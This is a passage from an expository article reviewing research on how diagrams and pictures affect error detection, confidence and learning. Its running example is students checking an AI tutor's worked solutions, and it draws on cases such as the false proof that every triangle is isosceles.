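Larkin and Simon's physics example shows how much can depend on the checker's knowledge. A *free-body diagram* shows one object and the forces on it as arrows. When an engine pulls two railway cars to the right and they speed up, the arrows pointing right on each car should be longer in total than those pointing left. An expert who has drawn the left-pointing arrows longer can see at a glance that something is wrong. But novices often put a force on the wrong car's diagram, and then the sum of the arrows is no longer useful. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams. Larkin and Simon suggest that diagrams are largely useless to students who haven't learned to draw conclusions from them.

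Checking a drawing against a solution also means using two representations together. In *The Functions of Multiple Representations* (1999), the psychologist Shaaron Ainsworth described three ways this can help. Representations can complement each other, as when a graph shows a trend and a table gives exact values. One can constrain how people interpret the other, as when a picture shows that the knife "beside" a fork is to its left. Learners can also build a deeper understanding by working out what the representations have in common.

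The ladder drawing helps mostly by constraining how the student interprets the algebra. The expression 5² + 3² looks reasonable until the student connects the 5 with the sloping line. Ainsworth also stressed that learners often struggle to make such connections. A student who looks at the algebra and the drawing without relating them may miss the mistake, despite having everything needed to catch it.

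### Details that the words leave open

Anyone who draws a triangle has to give it a particular shape, a detail that a written description can leave out. Stenning and Oberlander (1992), in *Implementing Logics in Diagrams*, call this property *specificity*. Graphics must specify certain kinds of information, including how things are arranged in space, which limits how abstract they can be. In their view, this also makes pictures easy to reason with, because there are fewer possibilities to consider.

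Stenning, Cox and Oberlander (1995), in *Contrasting the cognitive effects of graphical and sentential logic teaching*, agree with Larkin and Simon that diagrams take less work to use. But they attribute this to the limit on how much a diagram can leave unspecified, whereas Larkin and Simon attribute it to how easy diagrams are to search. They argue that a restricted written language could be just as easy to process, but readers would have more trouble discovering its limits and using them.

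A diagram's specificity does no harm when only one arrangement fits the facts. Cox, Stenning and Oberlander give the example of a manager who must assign six people to a row of six offices. Ms Green gets office 5 and can't have a smoker next door. Allen, White and Parker smoke. White and Black talk a lot and want to be neighbours. Parker needs silence on both sides, and Braun is on the phone all day.

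Drawing the offices as six boxes makes the puzzle quick to solve. Offices 4 and 6 must go to Black and Braun, the only other non-smokers. Black can't have office 6, because it is next only to Green's, so Black gets 4 and White gets 3. Parker can't sit next to White, so the full order is Parker, Allen, White, Black, Green, Braun. If a proposed solution put Black in office 6, the boxes would show that White couldn't be next to Black.

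Other problems leave several possibilities open. In another example from Cox and colleagues, industrial pollution puts mercury in drinking water, and the mercury causes a disease. Yet the disease is common on an island with no industry or pollution. Mercury may get into the island's water some other way, or the disease may have another cause. A single realistic picture of the island would have to show one explanation or the other, while a sentence can include both by joining them with "or".

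A graph can help a reader catch a mistake, though even a useful graph can suggest too much. Economists draw a falling line for how much people will buy at each price and a rising line for how much firms will sell. The lines cross at the market price. Larkin and Simon use such a graph to show what happens when a government taxes a product. The rising line moves up by the amount of the tax, but the crossing point moves up by less. A reader can therefore catch a solution that says the price rises by the full tax.

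But the graph also shows a particular rise, which depends on the slopes of the lines. Suppose firms sell Q units at a price of 2 + Q, people buy Q units at 10 − Q, and the tax is 2. The price buyers pay goes from 6 to 7, a rise of half the tax. If people instead buy Q units at 18 − 3Q, the price again starts at 6 but rises to 7.5, or by three quarters of the tax. The words "people buy less when the price goes up" fit both cases. A student could look at the first graph, which is correct, and wrongly conclude that buyers and sellers always split a tax equally.

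### Circles that settle too much

The orchestra's circles run into the same difficulty if the facts change slightly, so that all the violinists are vegetarians and some of the vegetarians are left-handed. It doesn't follow that some violinists are left-handed, because the left-handed vegetarians might all play the trumpet. But whoever draws a circle for left-handed people has to decide whether it overlaps the violinists' circle. An overlap suggests that some violinists are left-handed, and no overlap suggests that none are, but neither conclusion follows from the facts.

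Circles of this kind are called Euler diagrams, and arguments like this one, with two premises about groups and a conclusion, are called syllogisms. Calvillo, DeLeeuw and Revlin (2006) reported in *Deduction with Euler Circles: Diagrams That Hurt* that the circles could make people worse at syllogisms. Experimenters who used modified circles have found improvements, so the effect seems to depend on how a diagram represents the relations in the sentences.

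Venn diagrams avoid the problem by drawing the circles so that every possible combination has its own region. The person shades the empty regions and puts a cross where somebody belongs. In the orchestra example, the cross for a left-handed vegetarian would sit on the border between violinists and everyone else, showing that this player may or may not be a violinist.

The drawback is that the circles' positions no longer show that all violinists are vegetarians, so a reader has to know what the shading means. Shimojima's *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* examines this trade-off in detail for tables, which also make some conclusions easy to reach but limit what a person can express.

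### A proof that every triangle has two equal sides

The best-known case of a drawing that hides a mistake is a "proof" that every triangle is isosceles, meaning it has two equal sides. Take a triangle ABC. Draw the line that halves the angle at A, and the line that crosses BC at right angles through its midpoint. If these lines are parallel or identical, AB and AC really are equal. Otherwise they meet at a point F. From F, draw perpendiculars to the lines AB and AC, meeting them at G and H respectively. The proof goes as follows.

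1. The triangles AGF and AHF have the same angles and share the side AF, so AG = AH and FG = FH.
2. F is on the line through the middle of BC, so it is equally far from both ends, and FB = FC.
3. The right-angled triangles FGB and FHC now have two pairs of equal sides, so by Pythagoras GB = HC.
4. Therefore AB = AG + GB = AH + HC = AC.

The mistake is in the last step. Adding AG to GB gives AB only if G is between A and B, and adding AH to HC gives AC only if H is between A and C. The proof establishes neither condition. The usual sketch shows F inside the triangle and the feet G and H on the sides, so the additions look valid.

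Now let AB be 8 and AC be 6. By step 1, G and H are equally far from A, so call that distance t. By step 3, the distance from G to B equals the distance from H to C, so

|8 − t| = |6 − t|

The only solution is t = 7. G is therefore 7 from A and 1 short of B, while H is 7 from A and 1 *beyond* C on the extended side. With the points in their true places,

AB = 7 + 1 = 8

AC = 7 − 1 = 6

Steps 1 to 3 were correct. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *All triangles are isosceles* explains that the two sides differ by twice the short segment, or 2 × 1 here. UC Riverside's *The isosceles triangle fallacy* adds that whenever AB and AC differ in length, exactly one of the two feet lies between the corners.

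An accurate drawing makes the mistake easy to see. Bogomolny points out in *All Triangles Are Isosceles* that F is always outside the triangle, on the circle through its three corners. If BC is 7 units long, for example, F is about 1.9 units beyond it. Minnesota State University Moorhead's *Exercise 2.1. All triangles are isosceles triangles* tells students who can't find the flaw by reading to construct the figure in geometry software. The software calculates where the lines meet, so students can't put F where it suits the argument.

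A hand-drawn sketch can put F outside the triangle and still support the false proof. If it places both feet beyond the ends of the sides, AB is AG − GB and AC is AH − HC, which again come out equal. The Math Doctors' *False Proofs* discusses a version of the proof that seems very thorough because it considers F inside, on and outside the triangle. That version still reaches the false conclusion because it leaves out the only arrangement that can occur.

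### When the conclusion sounds reasonable

Readers of the isosceles proof at least know that something must be wrong and only have to find the mistake. The Math Doctors also describe a proof by a high-school student who believed that a four-sided figure must be a parallelogram if one pair of opposite sides and one pair of opposite angles are equal. The teacher thought it might be an original result and wrote in to ask if it was valid.

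The flaw was the same kind of unstated assumption about where a perpendicular meets a line. The mathematician who replied found it by building a four-sided figure that met the student's conditions but wasn't a parallelogram. When the mathematician sketched the figure again years later, the perpendiculars fell in different places, but the proof worked for both sketches. People tend to draw a figure the way they expect it to look, in this case like a parallelogram, and then find nothing wrong with it.

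A false general claim can be true of the figure on the page. To expose it, a checker needs a *counterexample*, a figure that satisfies all of the argument's assumptions but not its conclusion.

### Do people look for the figure that breaks the rule?

In *Counterexample search in diagram-based geometric reasoning*, Hamami, Mumma and Amalric (2021) tested whether people who hadn't studied mathematics at university can find such figures. They gave 24 adults 18 problems about points, lines and circles. In a typical problem, a point is inside a circle and on a line, so the line must cross the circle. If the point is outside the circle, the line may cross it or miss it. Participants drew the situation, noted whether the line crossed the circle in their drawing, and then judged whether it had to.

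When their drawing was correct, participants accepted 96.0% of the conclusions that had to be true and rejected 80.1% of those that didn't. If we treat the second kind as errors to catch, the false alarm rate was 4.0%, d′ was about 2.6 and c was about 0.45. Participants could tell the two kinds apart well but leaned towards accepting what their drawing showed. When they rejected a conclusion, they gave a correct counterexample 96.6% of the time.

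In a later experiment, 33 people worked from diagrams that Hamami and colleagues supplied, with ten seconds to answer each question. Each false generalisation appeared twice, each time with a different accurate diagram. In one diagram, a small change would have produced a counterexample. For instance, the line might barely cut the circle, so a slight turn would make it miss. The other diagram needed a larger change, as when the line ran deep through the circle. People rejected the false generalisation 73.5% of the time when a small change was enough and 64.4% of the time when a larger one was needed.

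The choice between two accurate drawings changed error detection by about nine percentage points. Hamami and colleagues suggest that people imagine moving a line or circle slightly and check whether the claim still holds. If the nearest counterexample is too far from the drawn position, they may not find it. In a separate experiment with 25 people, the researchers varied how many of the line's possible positions were counterexamples. When there were more, people answered about 0.4 seconds faster, but the difference in accuracy (67.6% against 64.5%) could easily have been chance.

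Everyone in these experiments had a diagram, so we can't tell from the results how many false claims people would have caught from the words alone. The inferences were also short, each with a single conclusion to test. In a long proof, a reader would first have to suspect a particular step, and the error in the isosceles proof goes unnoticed largely because readers don't think to question where the points are.

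### The same course helped some students and not others

The logicians Barwise and Etchemendy built Hyperproof, a program to teach logic with pictures and sentences side by side. One window shows blocks on a chessboard, and another lists statements about them. The program has several ways to leave details unspecified in a picture. Some symbols stand for a block whose size or shape is unknown, blocks of unknown location sit in a special part of the picture, and students can use several pictures to show alternatives.

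*Graphical effects in learning logic* (Cox, Stenning and Oberlander, 1994) compared 22 Stanford students who took a 12-week course with Hyperproof and 13 who took a course of the same length using the same program without the pictures, leaving the chessboard empty. The researchers couldn't assign students at random, but the students didn't know about the difference when they enrolled.

Before and after the courses, students answered questions about what someone could prove from a diagram of blocks and some statements, which is fairly close to checking whether a tutor's conclusion follows. The results depended on how good the students were at puzzles with a single solution, such as the six-offices puzzle.

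| Students' skill at single-solution puzzles | Scores after the course with pictures | Scores after the course without pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger | Rose | Fell |
| Weaker | Fell slightly | Rose slightly |

The pattern was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the stronger and weaker students in the course without pictures had started from different scores. Students who had learned without pictures improved more than those who had learned with them on written questions that asked them to analyse an argument. Both groups improved on written puzzles with a single solution, with no significant difference between them.

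The weaker students in the Hyperproof course look better when judged by their rough work on the written questions. They moved towards the tables and plans that a test-preparation book recommended for each problem, while weaker students in the other course moved away from them. Cox and colleagues note that moving away didn't necessarily make the second group worse at reasoning. Stenning and colleagues caution that this was the first course anyone had taught with Hyperproof, while teachers had been refining the conventional course for about half a century.

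## Do pictures make people too sure of what they know or are told?

The Hyperproof students worked with pictures for 12 weeks. Most experiments on learning with pictures are much shorter, often using just a page of text or a few minutes of animation. In a typical one, students learn how a tire pump works, either from a narrated animation or from the narration alone. They then answer questions the lesson didn't cover directly, such as why a pump might fail to push out any air. Students usually answer these better after learning from words and pictures than from words alone, which psychologists call the *multimedia effect*.

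Mayer (2023), in *Research based principles for designing multimedia instruction*, reports 13 comparisons of this kind by Mayer's own research group, with a median effect of d = 1.35. The measure d is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and is different from d′, which measures a checker's sensitivity. An effect that large would put the average student who had pictures above about 91% of students who had only words.

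Pictures in test questions have a smaller effect. *Multimedia effects in testing* (Schewior and Lindner, 2026) combined 42 studies and found that representational pictures, which show what a question describes, raised performance by 0.35 standard deviations. That would put the average student with a picture above about 64% of those without one. These studies are more relevant to checking a tutor's solution than studies of lessons are, because the students could look at the picture while they worked.

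Animations may help a little more than still pictures. *Instructional animation versus static pictures* (Höffler and Leutner, 2007) found an average advantage of 0.37. Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* reports the same figure as the average across Mayer's studies from 1990 to 2022. But Hendrick's average combines many design choices, such as whether to speak the words or print them, so it isn't a corrected version of the 1.35.

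### When pictures don't help

In Schewior and Lindner's review, decorative pictures had essentially no effect on performance (−0.02 standard deviations). Deeke and Binnie found a similar result in *The Impact of Decorative Images on Student Performance*. More than 1,900 undergraduates took an online library lesson with or without decorative images, and the two groups did about equally well on the quizzes.

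Interesting but irrelevant additions, called *seductive details*, can draw readers away from the explanation. An example is a dramatic photograph of a lightning strike in a lesson on how storms form. Hendrick lists removing such details among the most reliable ways to improve a lesson.

Pictures don't always cause this harm, though. Jaeger and Wiley (2010), in *Seductive Images and Metacomprehension of Science Texts*, found that readers understood more with seductive images than with no images. Scherer, Verkühlen and Dutke (2023), in *Effects of related decorative pictures on learning and metacognition*, added photographs of scenes such as a library and a mountain runner to an article about self-control. The 36 students who had the photographs learned more facts than the 35 who didn't, but were no better at applying them.

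*Learning With Diagrams and Visualizations* (Menendez, 2026) reviews theories that predict people gain less from a picture when they already know the subject, because less of what it shows is new to them. For example, highlighting the relevant part of a diagram may guide a beginner who doesn't know where to look, but give an expert one more thing to process. Menendez concludes that asking whether visualizations help is too simple, because the answer depends on the picture, the learner and the rest of the lesson.

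Results are especially mixed for pictures that contain information a student needs to solve the problem. Schewior and Lindner found that the effects of such pictures varied widely. Math word problems often use them. For example, a figure might give a ladder's length while the text gives only its distance from the wall, so the student has to combine the two. Many of the experiments are also small. In *Multimedia effect in problem solving*, Hu, Chen and colleagues collected 51 samples of people solving problems with and without equivalent pictures, and half of the samples had 63 people or fewer.

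### Students who liked diagrams but learned less

In *When Less is More*, Nagashima, Kilger and Aleven (2025) studied 69 students in grades 5 to 8 who practised algebra with a tutoring program for three days. At any step, students could ask for help in the form of *tape diagrams*, which show the two sides of an equation as bars. For 2x + 3 = 7, one bar has two pieces of length x and a piece of length 3, and the other has length 7. The program offered three diagrams, and the student had to pick the one that showed the correct next step before writing that step in symbols.

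After each set of problems, students rated how useful they found the diagrams. The average was 3.35 out of 5. Students who gave higher ratings used the diagrams more and started with lower test scores. Even among students with equal starting scores, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a final test score 0.24 standard deviations lower on questions about concepts and 0.16 lower on solving equations.

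Nagashima and colleagues suggest that some students relied too much on the diagrams, since each one showed them what to do next. That is plausible, but the students chose how often to use the diagrams, so the results can't show that the diagrams caused the difference. Students who liked the diagrams also solved fewer problems, and having less practice may explain some of the difference.

The diagrams were reliable, so the study doesn't test whether students would have noticed a wrong one. But it is another case where the people who rated a visual aid highly did not do best.

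### How well do people know what they have understood?

*Metacomprehension* is a person's judgement of how well they have understood something. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to read several texts, predict their score on a test about each, and then take the tests.

Suppose a student predicts scores of 80%, 60% and 40% on the heart, kidneys and nerves, but gets 60%, 40% and 20%. Each prediction is 20 points too high, so the student's *absolute accuracy* is poor. But the student has correctly ranked the topics from best to worst understood, so their *relative accuracy* is perfect. Someone with poor absolute accuracy may not realise that they need to check anything, while someone with poor relative accuracy may check the wrong things.

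Serra and Dunlosky (2010) showed that pictures can raise these predictions without improving the scores. *Student's metamemory knowledge about the impact of stereoscopic three‐dimensional presentations* (Dunlosky, Dudley and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiments, in which students read six paragraphs about how lightning storms develop, either as text alone or with a diagram for each paragraph. In the first experiment, students with diagrams predicted higher scores than those with only text, and they did score higher. The second experiment added a group whose pictures didn't improve their scores, but these students' predictions were just as high as those of the students with useful diagrams.

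Dunlosky and colleagues ran a similar study with video. Ninety undergraduates listened to a short lecture on the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. During the lecture, thirty saw only the ventricles' names on the screen, thirty watched an ordinary video, and thirty watched a 3D version through special glasses. All the students then predicted how many of the 12 ventricles they could name.

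| Presentation | Predicted score | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lecture only | 33% | 12% |
| Lecture with ordinary video | 43% | 33% |
| Lecture with 3D video | 48% | 43% |

The students who watched a video were more confident than those who only listened, but they were less overconfident, because the pictures raised their scores more than their predictions. The lecture was about where things are in the brain, which is hard to learn from words.

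In a second experiment, students who saw the 3D video predicted scores 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the ordinary one, but they did not score significantly higher. The ordinary video had already provided most of what the students needed, and the 3D effect seems to have increased their confidence more than their knowledge.

### When the diagram repeats the text

A diagram that explains a lesson can increase both confidence and understanding, which makes it hard to tell whether the extra confidence is justified. Jaeger and Fiorella (2024), in *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals*, avoided this problem by using diagrams that only repeated parts of the text. In their largest experiment on chemistry, 115 students each read four texts on topics such as gas laws and molecular collisions, with or without these diagrams.

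The students who saw diagrams predicted test scores 0.39 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, and rated their ability to draw the material 0.57 standard deviations higher. The two groups scored the same on the multiple-choice test, which asked them to connect ideas from different parts of the text. The diagram group did slightly better when asked to draw the material, but the difference was not significant.

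The diagrams also made students worse at predicting which topics they would do well on, but their predicted test scores were no further off on average. This can happen because some students underestimate themselves, and more confidence brings their predictions closer to their actual scores. So a picture can raise confidence without changing understanding, and still not make every student overconfident.

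The size of the boost is uncertain. In an earlier experiment with 163 students and biology texts, diagrams raised predicted test scores by 0.30 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. In another, with 48 students and the chemistry texts, diagrams had no clear effect on predicted scores.

Decorative pictures seem to be worse for self-judgement than explanatory ones. In a 2010 experiment, Jaeger and Wiley found that seductive images helped people understand the texts but made them less accurate at telling which texts they had understood. Cunnane's *Research corner* summarises their two follow-up experiments from 2014, in which readers who saw decorative images judged their own understanding less accurately than readers who saw explanatory images or none. According to Jaeger and Fiorella, the explanatory images improved self-judgement only when the researchers also prompted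 people to explain the text to themselves as they read.

The evidence on animations is less consistent. In *Picture This! Effects of Photographs, Diagrams, Animations, and Sketching on Learning*, Wiley (2019) concluded from work with a geoscience text that both photographs and relevant animations could create illusions of understanding, while sketching during reading did not. Jaeger and Fiorella describe the same study as finding that only decorative photographs made people's errors larger, while relevant diagrams and animations had no effect on error size. In *Analogies and Graphics can lead to Illusions of Understanding*, a summary of several experiments, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues warn that self-judgement may be especially poor when texts include diagrams, graphs or animations.

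### Is it the ease of reading or a belief about pictures?

Psychologists have proposed two reasons why a picture might make people overrate their understanding. One is *processing fluency*, the feeling that something is easy to take in. People can't directly observe how well they have learned something, so they rely on clues such as ease. A picture may make a text feel easier without making its argument clearer.

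The other is a belief that lessons with pictures teach better, which Dunlosky and colleagues call the multimedia-superiority hypothesis. A student who holds it may predict a higher score just because a diagram is present. In their survey, students said that 3D presentations were better for learning, and most preferred them. Readers also expect some kinds of textbook graphic to help more than others before they have read the text, when ease of reading can't yet have influenced them.

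Serra and Dunlosky's second experiment fits the belief explanation well, since pictures that didn't help produced the same confidence as diagrams that did help. But it doesn't rule out the ease explanation, because those pictures may have made the text feel easier to read. A single diagram could affect a student in both ways.

Jaeger and Fiorella asked students what they had based their judgements on. Some had used visual information to judge how well they could draw the chemistry. Of these, 19 of the 24 students without diagrams said they had relied on their own mental picture, while 30 of the 35 with diagrams said they had relied on remembering a picture they had seen. Remembering what a diagram looks like is easier than understanding it, and a student can mistake remembering for understanding.

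The same experiment suggests that pictures can make good self-checking habits less effective. Among students who read only the text, those who judged themselves by how well they could explain or remember it were much better at predicting which topics they would do well on than those who went by their interest or prior knowledge. Among students with diagrams, those who judged themselves by how well they could explain or remember the material had no such advantage.

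How a tutor could address this overconfidence depends on its cause. If students are confident because they believe in diagrams, the tutor could tell them that diagrams don't always help. If they are confident because the page feels easy, a warning may do less than asking them to explain the solution before they accept it.

### Photographs that make statements seem true

A person checking a tutor's answer has to judge whether a statement is true, which is different from judging whether they have understood a lesson. Research on photographs and trivia comes closer to this task. A photograph of a thermometer doesn't show which metal is inside. Yet people are more likely to accept claims like "the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium", which is false, when they see such a photograph. Psychologists call these photographs *nonprobative* because they provide no evidence either way, and call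 the effect *truthiness*, a word popularised by the comedian Stephen Colbert.

Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012), in *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, first tested the effect of photographs using the names of celebrities. Some people judged whether each celebrity was alive and others whether each was dead, so both groups had the same facts to check but opposite correct answers. Jarrett (2012), in *How the presence of an uninformative photo makes a statement more believable*, reports that 92 students in New Zealand and 48 in Canada took part. Some names appeared with a photograph of the celebrity at work.

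When the names were unfamiliar, the photographs made people more likely to say "true", whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. The two claims can't both be true, so the photographs can't have been helping people find the right answer. In signal detection terms, they changed response bias and not sensitivity. Newman and colleagues found the same effect with general knowledge claims, such as "giraffes are the only mammals that can't jump". They also found it when they replaced the photographs with short verbal descriptions, so the effect isn't specific to pictures.

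The best-supported explanation, according to Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), is that a photograph can make a claim easier to process. Another is that people treat the photograph as weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested these explanations with comparisons of the form "A is heavier than B". People read such a sentence by thinking about A first, so a photograph of A should make it easier to follow and a photograph of B should make it harder. If people were treating the photographs as evidence, the two should work about equally well. People accepted the claims more often with a photograph of A and less often with a photograph of B, which fits the ease explanation.

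Newman reported in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* that photographs increased belief in claims when people saw them with some claims but not others. When one group saw a photograph with every claim and another group saw none, the effect disappeared. Perhaps people notice that a claim is easy to process only when they can compare it with a harder one. If the same applied to drawings, sketches might make a tutor's solutions more convincing only if the tutor sketched some solutions and not others.

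Other researchers have had mixed results. Fenn and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time*, asked people to judge the same trivia again 48 hours later, without the photographs, and found that the effect lasted. But Pulm, Gast and Rummel (2024), in *A Picture Corrects a Thousand Words*, found no bias towards "true" immediately or after 48 hours. When they told people which claims were correct and showed a photograph with that feedback, people became better at telling true claims from false ones. Bogart, Loftus and colleagues, in *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, also found no increase in "true" answers in an experiment where people received misleading information.

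A tutor's drawing differs from all of these photographs because it appears to show why the answer is right. *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025) tested a closer case, AI-made images that seemed to provide evidence for news headlines. People believed false headlines more when the images were realistic and appeared to give strong evidence. Preliminary evidence also suggested that paying attention to the images' properties could reduce belief in the false headlines specifically. A geometry sketch copied from a wrong solution also provides apparent evidence for a false claim. However, a student can check the sketch against the question, while a newspaper reader usually has nothing to check a photograph against.

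### Pictures as mathematical arguments

Some pictures are meant to be the argument. For example, a picture of dots can show why the first four odd numbers add up to 16. It starts with one dot, and three more wrapped around two of its sides make a square of four. Adding five dots around that square in the same way, and then seven, makes a square with four dots on each side. The picture also suggests that the pattern continues, so the first n odd numbers always add up to n².

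Mathematicians have long disagreed about whether such a picture can prove anything. In *On the Persuasiveness of Visual Arguments in Mathematics*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) showed a visual argument of this kind to research mathematicians and successful mathematics undergraduates, either by itself or with text describing it. Both groups found the argument significantly more persuasive with the text. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos suggest that people worry less about relying on a picture when words accompany it.

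This result is not necessarily worrying, even though AI tutors nearly always provide words with their drawings. The text may have made the argument more persuasive by making it clearer, which would be a good reason to find it more convincing. The experiment also tested the effect of adding words to a picture, whereas a tutor that sketches adds a picture to words. The researchers did not test whether the text made people accept a false argument, such as the proof that every triangle is isosceles.

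### Brain scans and trivial graphs

Two of the best-known findings on how pictures persuade people have not held up well. In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave students short, made-up reports of brain research that contained reasoning errors. One report said that watching television and doing arithmetic activate the same part of the brain, and concluded that watching television improves arithmetic. Students rated the reasoning as somewhat better when the reports came with a brain scan than with a bar chart or no picture. If a brain scan can make people overlook a faulty step, a tutor's diagram might too.

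Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried to build on this result and couldn't, so they repeated the study. *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* describes ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. In the new and original data combined, adding a brain scan raised people's ratings by less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Two of the researchers, Newman and Garry, had reported the truthiness effect a year earlier, so they were unlikely to be biased against finding that pictures persuade.

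The replications were based on McCabe and Castel's last experiment, in which people read a news article about using brain scans to detect criminals and rated how much they agreed with its conclusion. The replications are therefore strong evidence that a brain scan image does little to make an article more convincing, but weaker evidence about whether it keeps readers from noticing a flaw such as the one in the television report.

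The second finding comes from *Blinded with Science* (Tal and Wansink, 2016). About 60 people read that a drug reduced the number of colds people caught, and some also saw a simple graph that repeated the information in the text. Of those who saw the graph, 97% believed that the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who didn't. Tal and Wansink argued that graphs persuade people because they look scientific.

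Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) considered another explanation in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*. The graph might have helped people understand how well the drug worked, and people who understand good evidence ought to believe it. In four replications with 623 people in total, adding a chart to the text made it no more persuasive, and sometimes less so. The chart may have slightly improved understanding.

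An experiment that tests only true or plausible claims can't separate these explanations. A good graph should make people more confident in a claim that the data support and less confident in one that they don't. Researchers would need to include false claims, as Newman and colleagues did with claims that celebrities were alive or dead.

### How far does this apply to a tutor's diagram?

Decorative pictures, diagrams that repeat what the text explains, and added realism such as 3D most clearly raise confidence without improving accuracy. When pictures increased how well people thought they had understood, the increase was usually between 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. Photographs can also make a claim seem truer, mainly when people can't judge it from their own knowledge, though not every experiment found this effect.

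Diagrams that carry real information have a different effect. In the ventricle experiment, they increased knowledge more than they increased confidence, but that lesson was accurate. If a tutor wrongly draws the wall as 5 metres high and the ladder as 5.8 metres long, a student who understands the drawing perfectly may come away with a clearer but mistaken idea of the problem.

To see how much a boost in confidence could matter, return to the invented student who checked 100 solutions without a drawing and flagged 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Suppose that a drawing adds no useful information but makes the student more willing to accept every solution, moving the cutoff for suspicion up by 0.4 standard deviations. The error detection rate falls from 0.6 to

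H = Φ(0.253 − 0.4) = Φ(−0.147) ≈ 0.44

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. The student now flags about 13 of the 30 wrong solutions, so roughly 5 more errors get through. False alarms also fall, from 14 to about 7 or 8.

The 0.4 comes from people's judgements of their own understanding, and nobody has shown that the full boost carries over to accepting a tutor's answers. But if it does, a drawing would also need to raise d′ by roughly 0.4 for the student to catch as many errors as before. A diagram that merely repeats the solution can't do that. The informative drawing in the earlier example raised d′ by about 1, which would more than make up for the extra confidence.

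## Does drawing the sketch yourself make you a better judge?

A student can glance at a tutor's finished diagram and feel that it makes sense, but drawing one takes more decisions. To sketch the ladder problem, a student has to pick out the ladder, the wall and the ground, make the wall upright, and write the 5 beside one of the three sides. A student who isn't sure where the 5 goes will find that out while drawing, but doesn't have to decide where it goes when reading the tutor's diagram.

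*Generative learning activities for online multimedia learning*, a 2024 paper, divides the work of drawing into selecting information, organising it into a coherent picture, and integrating it with what the student already knows. Writing a summary takes similar work, but a writer can stay vague about how things connect. A student can write "the piston pushes air into the tire" without knowing that a pump has valves. To draw the pump, the student has to show how the air gets out and what stops it from coming back.

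Bobek and Tversky (2016), in *Creating visual explanations improves learning*, had students explain a bicycle pump and chemical bonding either in pictures or in words. Students who explained in pictures learned more, although for the pump this was mainly true of those with weaker spatial skills. Bobek and Tversky suggest that pictures worked better because students could use them to check whether an explanation was complete and coherent.

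### Drawing compared with what?

Earlier reviews by the psychologists Logan Fiorella and Richard Mayer found that students who drew did better than a control group in 26 of 28 studies, with a median advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. *Generative learning activities for online multimedia learning* reports these figures and also says that students who wrote summaries did better in 26 of 30 experiments, with a median advantage of 0.50.

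The size of the advantage depends on what the control group does. Fiorella and Zhang (2018) sorted experiments by control group in *Drawing Boundary Conditions for Learning by Drawing*. Drawing consistently led to more learning than only reading the text or working with it in other ways. The results were mixed when the other students imagined the contents or studied a ready-made illustration, and may have depended on how much guidance students had while drawing.

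In *Learning with self-generated drawings and the impact of learners’ emotional states*, students who drew scored an average of 1.89 on questions that asked them to apply the lesson, compared with 1.37 for those who didn't draw, but they didn't remember more of it. Bobek and Tversky describe an experiment by Hall and colleagues in which students who drew their own illustrations did as well as students who received finished ones. Both groups did better than students who had only the text.

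In the first experiment in *Learning by Drawing* (Zhang and Fiorella, 2021), 107 college students studied a text on the human circulatory system. Some were given pictures, and others drew their own with written support. Those who drew spent more time and mental effort but learned no more than those given pictures.

An AI tutor can produce a picture in seconds, so the fairest test for tutoring is to compare drawing a sketch with studying a supplied picture. A student who draws instead of studying a good picture may not learn more, and will probably take longer.

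Some of the benefit may come from producing any explanation, drawn or not. Schindler and Richter (2023), in *Text Generation Benefits Learning*, combined experiments in which learners generated the contents of a text instead of just reading them. The average benefit was 0.41 standard deviations, and extra study time didn't explain it. Scheiter, Schleinschok and Ainsworth (2017), in *Why sketching may aid learning from science texts*, tested whether sketching has a further benefit by comparing it with written explanations. The two groups hardly differed overall, but among students who used their method well, the sketchers learned more.

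### Most students need help to draw something useful

In the 2024 experiment with an online animated lesson, writing summaries helped students apply what they had learned, but drawing without training did not. Many students draw what things look like and leave out how they work. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, asked 94 students to sketch the processes in six geoscience texts and told them boxes and arrows were fine. Only 30% of the sketches included an important causal idea, relation or comparison. Students did better on the test for a topic when their sketch of it included one.

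Teaching students what to draw can help them judge their own understanding. *Drawing to Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy* (2022) reports two studies with about 60 fifth graders each. Some children learned to draw the relationships in a text, and others to draw its details. If a text described a food chain, for example, a child drawing relationships might draw an arrow from a rabbit to a fox, while a child drawing details might draw a careful picture of the fox. The children who drew relationships understood the texts better than those who drew details or didn't draw, and were better at judging which texts they had understood.

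Teachers also have to decide whether students should draw with the text in front of them. Drawing from memory is more likely to reveal a gap, but the drawing may be worse. In *Can the effects of generative drawing on lasting learning be optimized* (2025), some students drew from memory and then continued with the text open, while others had the text throughout. Starting from memory gave no advantage on tests two and eight weeks later. The students who did so got more practice at recalling the material, but they seem to have understood less well how it fitted together.

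### Do people who draw know better what they have understood?

The previous section described how supplied pictures can make people overrate their understanding. A drawing that a student has struggled to finish might have the opposite effect. To find out, researchers often measure relative accuracy (how well a student's predicted scores rank the texts) with a statistic called *gamma*. They take every pair of texts and count the pairs that the student's predictions put in the right order (C) and in the wrong order (D), leaving out ties. Then

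G = (C − D)/(C + D)

Five texts make ten pairs. A student who orders eight of the pairs correctly and two incorrectly has a gamma of 0.6, while guessing gives about 0.

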